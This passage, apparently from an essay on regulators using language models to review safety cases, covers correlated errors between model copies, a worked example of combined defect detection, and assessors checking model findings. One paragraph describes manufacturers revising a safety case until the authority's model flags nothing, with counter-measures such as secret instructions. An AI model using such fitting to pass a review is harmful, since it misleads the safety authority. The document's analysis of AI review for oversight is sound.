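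The tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) are deliberately hard, because the shared facts must favour a wrong option even after a participant adds their own private fact. Newer models may do better, and a single model that reads every document doesn't depend on others to share information. The result is evidence against one particular design, in which an authority gives one model the hazard analysis and another the data files, and treats their agreement as a second opinion. Goldman's condition applies here too, because two copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same defects.

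A model would be valuable if it made different mistakes from the human reviewers. In the invented example, suppose it finds 30% of each kind of defect, independently of the engineer and the specialist. The three together would miss 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 of the defects, or about 25%, compared with 36% without the model. An authority could check how close a real model comes to this by running it on old safety cases whose defects are known, and on others with newly planted defects that cannot have been in its training data.

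Developers will also have access to language models, so a manufacturer could revise its safety case until the authority's model flags no problems, without changing the controller. As with training on the test data, a clean review would then show only that the text had been fitted to the reviewing model. To make this harder, the authority could keep its instructions to the model secret and give it the raw test records as well as the manufacturer's account of them.

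An assessor who relies on a language model must be able to check its work. Adelard argues that nuclear operators must, in a sense, be able to do a task themselves if they are to understand and own an AI system's output. If the same applies to assessors, a domain engineer at level 1 could not sign a language model's review of training data. An engineer at level 3 could ask the model which files support each finding, open several of them, and have a specialist repeat the most important search.
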